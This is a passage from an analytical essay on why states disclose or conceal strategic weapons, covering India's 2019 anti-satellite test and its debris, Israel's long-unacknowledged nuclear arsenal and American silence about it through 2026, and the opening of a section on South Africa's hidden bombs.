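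India therefore hid the failure from its voters but not from the United States. Nothing in the State Department's mild statement after the March test suggests that Washington had tried to prevent a second attempt, as it had tried to prevent a nuclear test in 1995.

### Why not keep it in reserve?

Indian weapons scientists had debated for years what to do with this capability. Tellis describes the choice as one between keeping it as a "force-in-being", a weapon that exists but that nobody has seen work, and proving it with a live intercept. Around 2010, DRDO officials were telling the press that India had the necessary "building blocks". *Still Lost in Space?*, an academic comparison of the Chinese and Indian tests, reports that DRDO had the capability by 2012 but that the government at the time did not approve a test. Set's *India's Space Power* (2019) dates the project's approval to 2016,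 two years after Modi took office, and the final preparations to the months after September 2018.

India had good reasons not to test. It had long opposed weapons in space, it depended on its own satellites for communications, weather forecasts and telemedicine, and a test might encourage other countries to hold their own. It could also have shown part of the capability without making debris, for example by flying an interceptor close past a satellite or through a chosen point in space. According to Tellis, the government decided that such a demonstration would not be convincing enough to deter China. A near miss would leave China unsure whether the guidance was good enough to hit a target as small as a satellite.

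Mission Shakti was the test's official name. According to the Indian government's *Frequently Asked Questions on Mission Shakti* (Consulate General of India, Shanghai, 2019), India chose a collision because that was the technology it had developed.

The test also revealed little. The United States, Russia and China already had anti-satellite weapons, so India was not exposing a unique method that a rival could then defeat, which is the main danger of disclosure in Green and Long's theory.

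### China, treaties, voters and pride

After China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in January 2007, Indian officials began to talk openly about protecting India's satellites. Tellis thinks the Chinese test was the whole reason for India's. Kanwal Sibal, a former Indian foreign secretary, said the weapon "redresses the India-China strategic balance", although Modi insisted the test was not aimed at any country. China is a good explanation for why India developed the weapon, but India waited twelve years to use it, and *Still Lost in Space?* (2023) argues that domestic politics explains the timing better.

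India also wanted a say in future rules. In the official answers, the government says it expects to help draft international law on an arms race in space "as a major space faring nation with proven space technology". The word "proven" matters because India exploded its first nuclear device too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Many Indians concluded that a capability held in reserve doesn't count when others write the rules. *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), a fact sheet from the Secure World Foundation, an American organization that studies space security, considers this a prime motive and says India probably wanted to be on the right side of any future ban.

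Fear of a coming ban also helps to explain India's 1998 nuclear tests, but in 2019 a ban on space weapons was much further off. Set argued for this motive in his paper and in an essay for CASI, an India research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, where he described a regime on space weapons as "impending". But he also notes in the paper that UN proposals had stalled since the 1980s, and that the joint Russian and Chinese draft treaty left room for weapons fired at satellites from the ground, the kind India tested. India may therefore have been guarding against a distant possibility, which could still have been reason enough because it expected the test to bring few penalties.

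The opposition said Modi was using the test to win votes. Since 10 March the election code had restricted government announcements that might give the ruling party an advantage, but the Election Commission ruled two days after the address that he had not broken it. Set and Tellis both doubt that the election was the main cause, because the project had been under way for two years or more and the first attempt came in February. That timing is limited evidence against an election motive, since a government approving the project in 2016 would have known roughly when the next election was due, and a success in February would also have been useful in the campaign. An election motive does fit the style of the announcement, which the prime minister made himself, on live television, within hours of the test.

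India first tried to hit the satellite two days before the terrorist attack that led to its air clash with Pakistan in late February. This timing counts strongly against another domestic explanation. The Space Review's *India's ASAT test and changing perceptions of space warfare* suggests that Modi needed to restore the armed forces' reputation after India lost a fighter in the clash. The clash may still have made success more welcome.

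DRDO had its own reason to want a success, because several of its projects for the armed forces had run into trouble. But it had wanted a test for years, so the change of government seems to have been decisive, as it was in 1998. Both times, India's scientists had been ready under earlier prime ministers, and a leader from the Bharatiya Janata Party let them go ahead.

*Still Lost in Space?* adds national identity to these explanations. Indian governments have treated difficult technology as proof that a former colony has become a modern power, and Modi called the test a moment of pride for every Indian. He also stressed that the technology was Indian and that only three other countries had it. Such pride is hard to separate from the wish for a seat in negotiations, since both depend on other people knowing about the weapon. An untested weapon would have done little for either, but it might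 have helped deter China, because Chinese planners could have taken India's missile programme seriously without a collision in orbit.

### The debris that stayed up

India chose a low target, at 282 kilometres, so that the air there would slow the wreckage and bring it down quickly. Officials said the debris would fall to earth "within weeks" and gave 45 days as the limit. *India Says Its Anti-Satellite Weapon Test Created Minimal Space Debris* (Urrutia, 2019) quotes the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, who expected most of the debris to burn up in three weeks but some to last about a year.

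The last of it took more than three years to come down. Secure World Foundation counts 130 trackable pieces, some of which the collision threw above 1,000 kilometres. (In April 2019 Tellis gave an early figure of about 400 fragments, 270 of them tracked.)

Even a low collision can send some debris into much higher orbits. A satellite in a circular orbit at 282 kilometres moves at about 7.7 kilometres per second. If a fragment leaves the collision with an extra 0.2 kilometres per second in the direction of travel, it climbs to about 1,000 kilometres on the far side of the Earth before falling back to the height where it started. That extra speed is less than 3 per cent of the satellite's own, and small compared with the 9.8 kilometres per second at which the satellite and the interceptor met. The fragment meets denser air only at the bottom of each orbit, so it loses height slowly. Its path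 crosses the altitude of the International Space Station, about 400 kilometres.

| Test | Altitude of the collision | Debris | When the government announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | Over 3,500 trackable pieces, more than 2,500 of them still in orbit 18 years later | Twelve days afterwards |
| United States, February 2008 | About 250 km | Most fell within weeks | Beforehand |
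| India, March 2019 | 282 km | 130 trackable pieces, the last of which took over three years to fall | The same day |

The United States said it shot down its satellite because the toxic fuel could hurt people on the ground, though some analysts thought it was responding to China. The harm from India's test was much closer to that of the American test than the Chinese one, but India underestimated how long the debris would stay in orbit by a factor of more than twenty.

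NASA protested at once because its administrator, Jim Bridenstine, was worried about the space station. NDTV reported that the agency called the test a "terrible, terrible thing". The Indian businessman Anand Mahindra responded by accusing the Americans of hypocrisy. The State Department only "took note" of India's statements about debris and reaffirmed the two countries' partnership. China and Russia were cautiously neutral, and many other governments said nothing.

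No government imposed sanctions on India for the test. American law had required them after India's nuclear tests in 1998, but no such law covered destroying a satellite, and India had broken no treaty. Tellis adds that India saw an advantage in testing while a friendly American administration was in office. Because the penalties were close to zero, even a modest gain in prestige or bargaining power made the test worthwhile.

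### A weapon for the least likely attack

The test showed that an Indian interceptor could find and hit a small object in low orbit. It also tried out the infrared sensor and steering system that India needs for missile defence, so Pakistan as well as China had reason to take notice.

But India hit its own satellite, in an orbit it had chosen, on the second attempt after the first failed. An enemy satellite could manoeuvre to avoid being hit. According to The Space Review's *The implications of India’s ASAT test*, DRDO is confident that it could reach targets up to 1,000 kilometres, but has demonstrated less than a third of that. Satellites in the highest orbits, some 36,000 kilometres up, are far beyond the reach of this type of interceptor.

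The Space Review argued in 2019 that India had gained an advantage over China, which has more satellites and so more to lose. Tellis replies, in effect, that deterrence depends on how China would attack. Since 2007 China has invested in jamming, lasers, satellites that can grab others, and cyberattacks on ground stations, most of which leave no debris. If China jams an Indian satellite, a threat to blow up a Chinese one is hardly credible, because the debris would endanger everybody's satellites, including India's. On this view the interceptor deters only physical attacks on Indian satellites, which are the kind China is least likely to make.

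Tellis's argument is stronger, and later events support it. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* finds that armed forces have used only non-destructive means against space systems in war. India has also begun to look for other ways to protect its satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward 'Bodyguard' Satellites* lists it among the countries that are planning or building satellites to guard their other satellites.

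DRDO still describes the test in terms of deterrence. Its *Anti-Satellite Missile* (2020) calls the test a milestone in safeguarding India's space assets. Nobody can check whether the test has deterred attacks, since China had not destroyed an Indian satellite before it either.

### Pledges without the other three

Shortly after India's test, Panda wrote in *How India's breakthrough as an 'elite space power' devalues discovery and innovation* that it was now too late for a full ban on anti-satellite tests. In November 2021, Russia destroyed a defunct spacecraft, creating more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris. The International Space Station had to move to avoid some of them the following June.

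This test prompted the United States to promise in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which climb from the Earth and hit a satellite without entering orbit (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). It was the first country to do so, and 37 others had made the same promise by January 2025, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

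The number of countries that have joined the pledge makes it look stronger than it is. When Britain and South Korea joined in October 2022, Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests* noted that the United States was the only member that had ever shown the capability. Russia, China and India, the other three countries that have destroyed satellites, stayed out. The pledge also covers only destructive tests, not the development of the missiles, their use in war or tests that hit nothing. China is suspected of carrying out several tests that hit nothing since 2007.

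In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to commit not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. The vote was 155 in favour, with China against and India abstaining. Secure World Foundation had suggested that India might need a successful test politically before it could support talks on a ban. India's abstention on the first real proposal fits poorly with that suggestion, and with the theory that India tested to prove its capability before a ban.

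India may have stayed out of the American pledge for several reasons. It has long preferred binding treaties to voluntary promises. It also had no part in drafting the pledge, and according to *Still Lost in Space?*, it opposed a European code of conduct for space largely because nobody had asked it to help write the text. In 2019, DRDO's chairman said India needed no more tests "in this orbit", which left open a test in a higher one. The pledge treats countries that have tested the same as those that have not, so India's test gave it no special position.

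By 2026 governments were talking more openly about weapons in space. In September the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit. WYSO's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) reports that he did not say what they were or how they worked, so he announced the weapons without demonstrating them. Common Dreams' *Trump Pentagon Marks Outer Space as 'Warfighting Domain'* later cited a Reuters report that China had tested a kinetic weapon able to attack satellites. The Pentagon said it knew of the test, and China's foreign ministry restated its commitment to the peaceful use of space. President Trump responded, "we test weapons in space".

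Neither step necessarily breaks the 2022 pledge, which does not cover weapons in orbit and which China never made. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that the United States has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008 but has never written that restraint into law, so a president could end it without asking Congress. In August 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* called for a ban on tests that create debris, arguing that a ban would benefit every country active in space. The case is strong, since such tests have left 2,773 catalogued pieces in orbit, most of them from China's 2007 test. But India's reasons for testing included prestige and a place in negotiations, and an argument about military value does not address those reasons.

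## How has Israel kept a widely known arsenal unacknowledged?

Modi told Indians about their satellite interceptor within hours of the test, but no Israeli government has confirmed that Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967. Foreign governments, historians and Israeli newspaper readers all know about the weapons, so secrecy can't explain why they remain unacknowledged. Israel has avoided acknowledging them through a carefully worded promise, a way of storing the weapons that fits the promise, military censorship, and the United States' practice of not asking about them.

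### What "introduce" means

Since the mid-1960s Israel has promised, first in private and then in public, that it "will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East". It had no nuclear weapons when it first made this promise. Cohen (2019) explains in *Israel's NC3 Profile*, a study of how Israel controls its arsenal, that Israeli technicians improvised two or possibly three nuclear devices in late May 1967, as war with its Arab neighbours approached. Colonel Yitzhak Ya'akov, the army's link to the weapons laboratories, drew up a plan called Shimshon (Samson). If Israel faced destruction, two helicopters would carry a device and its crew to an empty part of the eastern Sinai, where the crew would explode it as a demonstration. The chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, approved the plan, but Israel won the war in six days and never needed it. Cohen, who interviewed Ya'akov decades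 later, thinks Shimshon was closer to an improvised exercise than to something Israel's leaders seriously considered.

In November 1968 Rabin was ambassador in Washington, negotiating to buy F-4 Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, the Pentagon's negotiator, wanted Israel to sign the NPT in return, and he asked what "introduce" meant. Warnke thought that a state introduced nuclear weapons by having them, but Rabin answered that it had to test them and declare them publicly. According to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), this answer made Warnke realize that Israel already had the bomb. Rabin had in fact approved a plan to explode one the year before.

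President Johnson told Warnke not to press the point, and in the letters that completed the sale each government reserved its own interpretation. Under Rabin's definition, Israel can build any number of weapons and still keep its promise, as long as it doesn't test them or talk about them.

### What Nixon's advisers wanted

After Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, his officials argued in secret for most of the year about Israel's bomb. They largely agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop short of producing weapons, but they disagreed about how hard to press Israel.

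Warnke stayed at the Pentagon for a few weeks and urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to apply heavy pressure, beginning with an approach from the president. Laird agreed. Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*, think Warnke's memorandum helped set off the debate. Joseph Sisco, who ran Middle Eastern policy at the State Department, was just as worried but doubted that pressure would work. He thought only open pressure could have any effect, and that it would cause a political storm at home.

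In April Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a formal study called NSSM 40. He kept the government's arms-control agency out of it, and the Atomic Energy Commission took no part, although its experts had visited Dimona, Israel's reactor in the Negev desert. Burr and Cohen suspect that Kissinger wanted to avoid giving Laird allies. In the study, the State Department proposed to start with persuasion and get tougher if Israel did not respond, while the Pentagon wanted to be tough from the start. At a meeting on 26 June, Laird's deputy, David Packard, suggested a compromise in which the United States would accept a secret research programme if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy nuclear weapons. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the treaty, but nobody at the meeting seems to have objected.

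Israel wanted the Phantoms badly, so the main question was whether Washington would threaten to withhold them. Packard warned Laird on 14 July that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Two days later Kissinger told Elliot Richardson, the number two at the State Department, that Nixon was "leery" of using the jets as leverage. American officials could therefore make requests but had no means of enforcing them.

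Kissinger was already considering a smaller goal. In a draft memorandum from about 19 July, he still thought the Phantoms might give some leverage, but he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He suggested that the United States might really want to keep Israel's possession from becoming "an established international fact". Nobody knows whether Nixon read this draft, but he followed the policy it describes.

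On 29 July Richardson and Packard asked Rabin for an assurance that "non-introduction" meant not possessing nuclear weapons, for progress towards signing the NPT, and for a promise not to produce or deploy the Jericho missile for three years. Rabin avoided all three requests. In late August he said the subject was difficult for his government so close to an election, and that Prime Minister Golda Meir would take it up with Nixon herself.

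### A conversation without a record

Nixon and Meir talked alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969, while Kissinger was in another room with Rabin and the secretary of state. Burr and Cohen know of no record of the conversation in either country's archives. Nixon told his ambassador to Israel, Walworth Barbour, that he had dictated one, but when Barbour and Sisco tried to get it, Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen it. Meir refused for the rest of her life to say what Nixon had told her, and Rabin wrote in his memoirs that the two leaders' understandings were informal.

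Kissinger's later memoranda to Nixon are the best evidence of what the president told Meir. According to them, Nixon said his main concern was that Israel not visibly introduce nuclear weapons or begin a test programme. The account is second-hand, but it was addressed to Nixon, who could have corrected it.

Historians can only infer what Meir told Nixon. Cohen and Burr think she probably admitted, openly or by implication, that Israel already had the capability, and she may have assured him that it was a last resort. In the early 1960s she had argued for telling the Americans the truth, and in 1992 Nixon said on television that he had known for certain that Israel had the bomb. He would not name his source. Meir is a plausible one, but Nixon also had intelligence reports. Days before the meeting, the State Department had told the White House, in a paper cleared by the CIA, that Israel "might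 very well now have a nuclear bomb".

In early October Rabin finally answered the questions from July, and Kissinger advised Nixon on each answer:

| What Washington had asked for | Rabin's answer | Kissinger's advice |
|---|---|---|
| An assurance that Israel would not possess nuclear weapons | Israel will not become a nuclear power | Accept it as a private promise similar to the one that non-nuclear members of the NPT make |
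| No Jericho missiles for three years | No deployment until at least 1972 | Accept it if Israel agrees to talk again in 1971 or before deploying any |
| Signature of the NPT | The new government will consider it | Ask Meir to try hard to win over her cabinet |

Kissinger asked Rabin how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own wording. About a week later, Rabin told Richardson that to "introduce" nuclear weapons meant to change from a non-nuclear weapons country into a nuclear weapons country. Kissinger welcomed this definition because it sounded like the NPT, and he told Nixon that it gave the administration "a rationale for standing down". But Israel had missed the treaty's 1967 deadline for counting as a nuclear-weapon state, so under the treaty's definition it could not break its promise not to introduce nuclear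 weapons, however many bombs it built.

In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of Nixon's talk with Meir, Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. Kissinger replied that he would pass the message on.

Historians usually call this a bargain. Cohen describes a secret deal in which the United States tolerates Israel's weapons as long as they stay undeclared and untested. That fairly describes how the two governments have behaved since, but it may make the meeting sound more like a negotiation than it was, because Nixon had given up his leverage in July and Meir promised nothing beyond what Israel was already doing. In their 2006 article, Cohen and Burr say the understanding was tentative at first and became a strict code of conduct over time.

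### The end of the Dimona visits

American scientists had visited Dimona roughly once a year since the Kennedy administration to check that Israel was not building weapons there. They found nothing, and at the end of 1967 the State Department still believed that Israel had not started a weapons programme. But in February 1967 Israeli sources had told the US embassy that Israel had finished, or would soon finish, a plant at Dimona for extracting plutonium. Ynetnews' *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb* reports that the Americans then judged Israel to be six to eight weeks from a bomb and considered that it might be systematically deceiving them.

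The last visit took place in July 1969. According to the documents in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), the Israelis restricted the team so much that it could not make a full examination. The scientists partly blamed Washington, which they said was not prepared to support a real inspection. Barbour asked Meir for another visit and did not get one. Rabin told Richardson that July that the visits gave the United States a close look at Israel's nuclear work.

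After the Nixon-Meir meeting, the White House stopped the visits without telling the officials who arranged them. In June 1970, a State Department official was still trying to schedule the next one. Laird later recalled that Kissinger had kept the proposal from the senior committee because he feared losing the vote.

The inspectors at Dimona gave false reassurance for years, unlike those in Baliga and Sjöström's model. By 1969 even a good inspection would have been awkward for Nixon, because finding a weapon would have left him with written proof of something he had decided not to know officially.

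### What each side gained

Israel received its Phantoms without signing the NPT, admitting inspectors or slowing its programme. The United States later also gave it political cover at the conferences where NPT members review the treaty.

Silence let Nixon avoid a fight with Israel's many supporters in the United States. It also spared him a public defeat for the NPT, which was not yet in force in 1969 and which Washington was asking other countries to join. The State Department had warned him that if Israel became known as a nuclear power, most of the world would hold the United States responsible. Sisco had predicted more tension between Israel and the Arab states and a greater danger of conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kissinger's doubts about the treaty made the choice easier. When two of his staff lobbied him to support it, he told them that any country with serious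 security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere.

Commentators often list relief from American aid laws as another benefit of Israel's silence. For example, Middle East Online's *The death of ambiguity* says that the 1969 arrangement let Washington ignore its own laws on aid to nuclear-armed countries. Avoiding the Glenn Amendment can't have been a motive in 1969, because Congress did not pass it until 1977. After that, silence became more valuable, since an official finding about Israel's weapons could put American aid at risk. The size of that risk is unclear, because Israel built its first devices ten years before the law existed. The members of Congress who asked for an end to the silence in 2026 took the risk seriously enough to offer new legislation, and pointed out that Congress had made an exception for India and presidents had issued waivers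 for Pakistan.

### Weapons in pieces

Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had to turn the diplomatic formula of "non-introduction" into instructions for the people who handled the weapons. They set up a committee under Tzvi Zur, a former chief of staff, which took the phrase to mean that Israel should keep its weapons unassembled. Civilians from the nuclear agency kept the cores, and the armed forces kept the aircraft and missiles. Cohen points out that, in a literal sense, Israel then had no nuclear weapons, only the means to assemble them. The separation was also a safety measure, because nobody could launch a nuclear weapon quickly.

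The Atomic Energy Commission was public, but from 1966 its director also ran a classified body, the Minhal Madaii or Scientific Authority, which was responsible for the weapons. Israel has since abolished the classified body and put everything under the commission. The nuclear agency's archives are closed, and its written record may have gaps. Shalheveth Freier, who headed the agency in 1973, told Cohen that he ordered his staff to stop communicating in writing when war broke out that year.

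The 1973 war was the hardest test of the policy. On 7 October, a day after Egypt and Syria attacked, Dayan feared for Israel's survival. He asked Meir to let him prepare for a nuclear "demonstration", to save time if one became necessary, and she refused. There is some evidence that officials moved nuclear components to air bases. The journalist Seymour Hersh alleged that Israel did this to blackmail the United States into sending more help, but a later study that Cohen took part in concluded that the steps were precautions and not intended as a signal to anyone.

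It is hard to keep weapons unassembled at sea. Israel has six German-built Dolphin submarines, which many analysts think can fire nuclear missiles. Cohen asks whether the submarines carry nuclear weapons on patrol and, if so, whether the weapons are assembled and who looks after them, but he has no answers. If a submarine does carry a finished warhead, Israel no longer keeps its promise in the literal sense, though it still does in Rabin's.

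### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash between southern Africa and Antarctica. Dilawar writes in *The Only Mystery About Israel's Nukes Is When They Might Be Used*, citing the Federation of American Scientists, that American intelligence at the time believed the flash was an Israeli test with South African logistical support. The National Security Council seems to have thought it was nuclear too, since a council memorandum from a month later, cited in the Israel profile from the American nuclear security organization NTI, is titled "South Atlantic Nuclear Event".

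President Carter's panel of scientists disagreed. It thought a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite, so that sunlight reflected from the debris looked like an explosion.

Carter had strong reasons to hope that the panel was right. An Israeli test would have violated the 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, broken the understanding with Nixon, and triggered the two-year-old Glenn Amendment. It would also have come six months after Egypt and Israel signed the peace treaty he had brokered. The panel's explanation may still be right, but its finding is weaker evidence than one from a body with nothing at stake. The doubts of the CIA and several government laboratories count for more, since the administration would have preferred them to agree with the panel.

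The case remains open, and that uncertainty was enough for Israel to maintain its opacity. The flash came from an empty ocean, so its location did not point to any one country. No government claimed it, and the United States did not officially blame anyone. An explosion in the Negev would have made it much harder for Israel to say nothing.

### Vanunu and the censor

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* of London a detailed account of Israel's weapons work, with photographs of weapon components. Nobody has credibly refuted the account. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and an Israeli court tried him behind closed doors and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

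Before Vanunu's disclosures, foreign experts knew that Israel could make nuclear weapons. Afterwards, Cohen writes, they agreed that it had a small but advanced arsenal, though not on how many warheads it held. The disclosures changed very little politically. They came from an individual whom the state treated as a criminal, so Israel did not have to endorse or answer them. Other governments that preferred to avoid the subject could continue to do so.

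Israeli officials have also let the truth slip. In December 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert told a German television channel that Iran wanted nuclear weapons "as America, France, Israel, Russia". Six days earlier Robert Gates, the nominee for US defense secretary, had listed Israel among the nuclear powers around Iran in Senate testimony. In November 2023 an Israeli minister, Amichai Eliyahu, told a radio interviewer that Israel had the option of using a nuclear weapon against Gaza. None of these remarks became policy. Opacity can survive leaks and careless interviews because it depends on what governments formally acknowledge, and a government can decline to repeat what one of its members said.

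Israel's censor works on the same principle. In November 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published its latest Nuclear Notebook on Israel, a regular survey by Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists. The Israeli news site ynet published a long summary in Hebrew, including the estimated number of warheads, the missile base with its 23 bunkers and the building work at Dimona. It said that the details came from the foreign article and that the censor had approved them. Israelis can therefore read detailed foreign assessments of the arsenal without learning whether their own government agrees with them.

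The Notebook puts the arsenal at about 90 warheads, the same as in 2021. According to The National, Israel may have accumulated 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, in theory enough for 160 to 250 weapons. At the implied four to five kilograms per weapon, 90 warheads would use only a third to a little over half of the plutonium. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle prefer the estimate of 90 because Israel has few aircraft and missiles to carry nuclear weapons and probably holds some plutonium in reserve. They think it stores the warheads disassembled and underground, away from the air bases, which fits the practice of the 1970s.

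Israel can also send signals without acknowledging its arsenal. During the war with Iran in 2026, a Dolphin submarine surfaced off the coast. The army reportedly called this routine activity and cleared a photograph of it for publication, which a government that wanted to hide its deterrent would have no reason to do. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle think that occasional submarine voyages through the Suez Canal are also meant as signals to Iran.

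### Washington's silence in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 to keep it from getting a nuclear weapon, and Iran fired missiles towards Dimona. The war made American silence about Israel's own weapons harder to defend. At a hearing on 25 March, Joaquin Castro, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, what nuclear capabilities Israel had, and DiNanno said he could not answer. The same month, he told senators how large he believed China's secret tests had been.

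On 4 May Castro and 29 other House Democrats sent Secretary of State Marco Rubio a letter containing eleven questions (Congressman Castro's office, 2026). They asked what weapons Israel has, whether Dimona produces plutonium, whether Israel had told Washington of any red lines for nuclear use in the war, and who had told American officials not to discuss the subject. They cited a 1974 American intelligence estimate, released in 2008, which concluded that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. Even so, they called Israel's programme "potential".

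*Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026) describes the letter as a rare effort by members of Congress to challenge the policy. The historian Avner Cohen called it a break with a half-century taboo. The State Department replied by referring the lawmakers to the Israeli government for questions about Israel's capabilities.

When Secretary Rubio appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 3 June, Congressman Castro asked him directly whether Israel had nuclear weapons. According to Antiwar's article *Rubio: 'Most of the World Assesses' That Israel Has Nuclear Weapons*, Rubio said that "most of the world" thinks so, but that Israel has never acknowledged it and the United States, as part of its foreign policy, doesn't discuss it that way either. Castro called this "a very bizarre response". In *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary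 Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*, published by his office, Castro says that Rubio also committed to providing more information.

Rubio went further than DiNanno, but he attributed the claim to the rest of the world, much as an Israeli editor attributes it to foreign sources. This let him state it without the United States confirming it.

Yonatan Touval, a researcher at the Israeli foreign-policy institute Mitvim, argues in *The Iran War Is Eroding Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* (*Foreign Policy*, 2026) that the war is weakening the policy. He observes that for decades, discussion in Washington focused on what Iran was building and avoided what Israel already had. Opacity was meant to reduce the diplomatic pressure that came with being a nuclear power, not to fool Israel's enemies, who had long treated it as one. It also let the United States protect Israel's military advantage without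 having to defend it openly in non-proliferation bodies.

Touval's evidence of change includes remarks by people in government. Al Jazeera's *Dimona Comes Out of the Shadows*, an Arabic summary of his article, recounts that the White House adviser David Sacks suggested that Israel might use a nuclear weapon if the war escalated, and that President Trump responded publicly that Israel would never do so. American officials had previously avoided the subject altogether. Touval fears that other countries will start treating Israel as a declared nuclear power, and that it will lose the benefits of silence without becoming any safer.

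He is right that the subject has become easier to raise in Washington, but the policy has survived so far, and Middle East Online's claim that the war "killed" it goes much too far. Israel has acknowledged nothing, its censor is still at work, and a secretary of state, asked directly, restated the American position. The letter came from 30 of the 435 members of the House, all from the minority party. A change in American politics may matter more than the letter, because silence about Israel's bomb has always depended on American politicians who saw nothing to gain by breaking it. After heavy Republican losses in the November midterm elections, Vice President JD Vance listed the relationship with Israel among the issues that had driven voters away.

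### The case for ending opacity

In 2006 Cohen and Burr called for a new arrangement in which Israel would tell the truth about its weapons, arguing that total secrecy is out of place in a modern democracy. The early history supports them. In the 1950s and 1960s David Ben-Gurion kept most of his cabinet, the parliament and even the generals out of the nuclear programme, and Shimon Peres, who ran it for him, admitted decades later that some of this may have been illegal. Israelis can't easily debate a weapon that their government won't admit to having. Castro and his colleagues make a similar complaint about the United States, where Congress has to oversee a war alongside a nuclear-armed ally without an official account of that ally's weapons.

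The lawmakers also object to the double standard. The United States openly discusses the weapons of seven other countries, including its allies Britain and France, while it presses Iran over a bomb that Iran does not have. Cirincione also supports the lawmakers' demand in *Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons*. Cohen and Burr argue that governments can't properly discuss a Middle East free of nuclear weapons while the only country in the region that has them won't acknowledge them. Israel also can't easily seek an exemption from the nuclear-trade rules like India's without saying which of its facilities are military. Those rules matter in practice because the Dimona reactor is more than 20 years past its design life. According to the Nuclear Notebook, Israel wants to run it until 2040 and may struggle to buy a replacement abroad because Israel is outside the NPT.

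Louis René Beres, an American political scientist, argues in Israel National News' *Post "Roaring Lion"* that Israel should move gradually to "selective nuclear disclosure". An enemy may know that Israel has the bomb but doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike or get through air defences, or that Israel would ever use a very powerful one. Beres wants Israel to reveal enough to remove these doubts. In BESA Center's *After the Iran War*, he also warns that an attack on Dimona could lead Israel to escalate to nuclear war even if the attacker had no nuclear weapons. If so, Iran would be safer knowing where Israel's limits are, and so would American troops in the region. The lawmakers asked about red lines for this reason.

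Israel's rivals are already certain that it has the bomb, so the earlier formula for disclosure reduces to prestige minus penalties and countermeasures, which is probably negative for Israel. Beres's argument adds a benefit the formula leaves out, since disclosure could make rivals surer that the weapons would work or that Israel would use them. But Israel can show some of this by letting people see its submarines, and a detailed description of how its weapons survive an attack would also help an enemy plan one.

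### Would a declared arsenal press others to match it?

The main reply to these arguments is that a declaration would push Israel's rivals to build their own bombs. Sisco predicted in 1969 that a nuclear-armed Israel would encourage proliferation in the Arab world. Arab governments would learn nothing new from a declaration now, but it would take away their excuse for doing nothing, much as Fetter expected a vivid test to do. Pakistan tested 17 days after India did in 1998, although it learned little new from India's tests. But Pakistan already had a bomb and no Arab state does, so an Arab response would take years and face much stronger international opposition.

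The regional record gives this argument only partial support. Iraq and Syria both began secret nuclear programmes while Israel said nothing about its own, so opacity did not prevent an arms race as completely as its defenders sometimes claim. However, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2023 that Saudi Arabia would have to get a nuclear weapon if Iran did, and he did not say this about Israel, which has had one for more than half a century. An unacknowledged bomb may be easier for neighbours to tolerate, or Saudi Arabia may simply fear Iran more, in which case an Israeli declaration might change little.

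The reply is strongest against a formal Israeli announcement and weakest against a confidential American answer to Congress. A classified briefing could answer much of the complaint about accountability, and Arab governments would not have to respond to it. When Congress asked State Department officials in 1975 what they knew, they refused to go even that far. The CIA was willing to say that Israel had produced nuclear weapons, but the officials feared that a leaked statement "would have the effect of fact". That fear was reasonable when the American government had never said so in public, but it is harder to justify now that a secretary of state has told an open hearing what most of the world believes.

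## Why did South Africa hide its bombs, and when did it plan to reveal them?

South Africa's government hoped to use its nuclear weapons to get help from the United States, which objected to apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule, and did not want the country to have the weapons. The government decided in advance when it would reveal them, whom it would tell first, and what it would do if nobody helped. Israel, by contrast, has never said when it would admit to having nuclear weapons.

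### The test site in the Kalahari

The programme grew out of research on explosives for mining. In 1971 the minister of mines let the Atomic Energy Board, the state's nuclear research body, work secretly on nuclear explosives for peaceful uses. In 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster approved a limited explosive capability and an underground test site. Officials disagree about when the purpose became military. In his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), de Klerk dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974. Waldo Stumpf, who later ran the state Atomic Energy Corporation, dated the change to 1977. Both men cite fear of the Soviet Union, whose Cuban allies began arriving in Angola in 1975.

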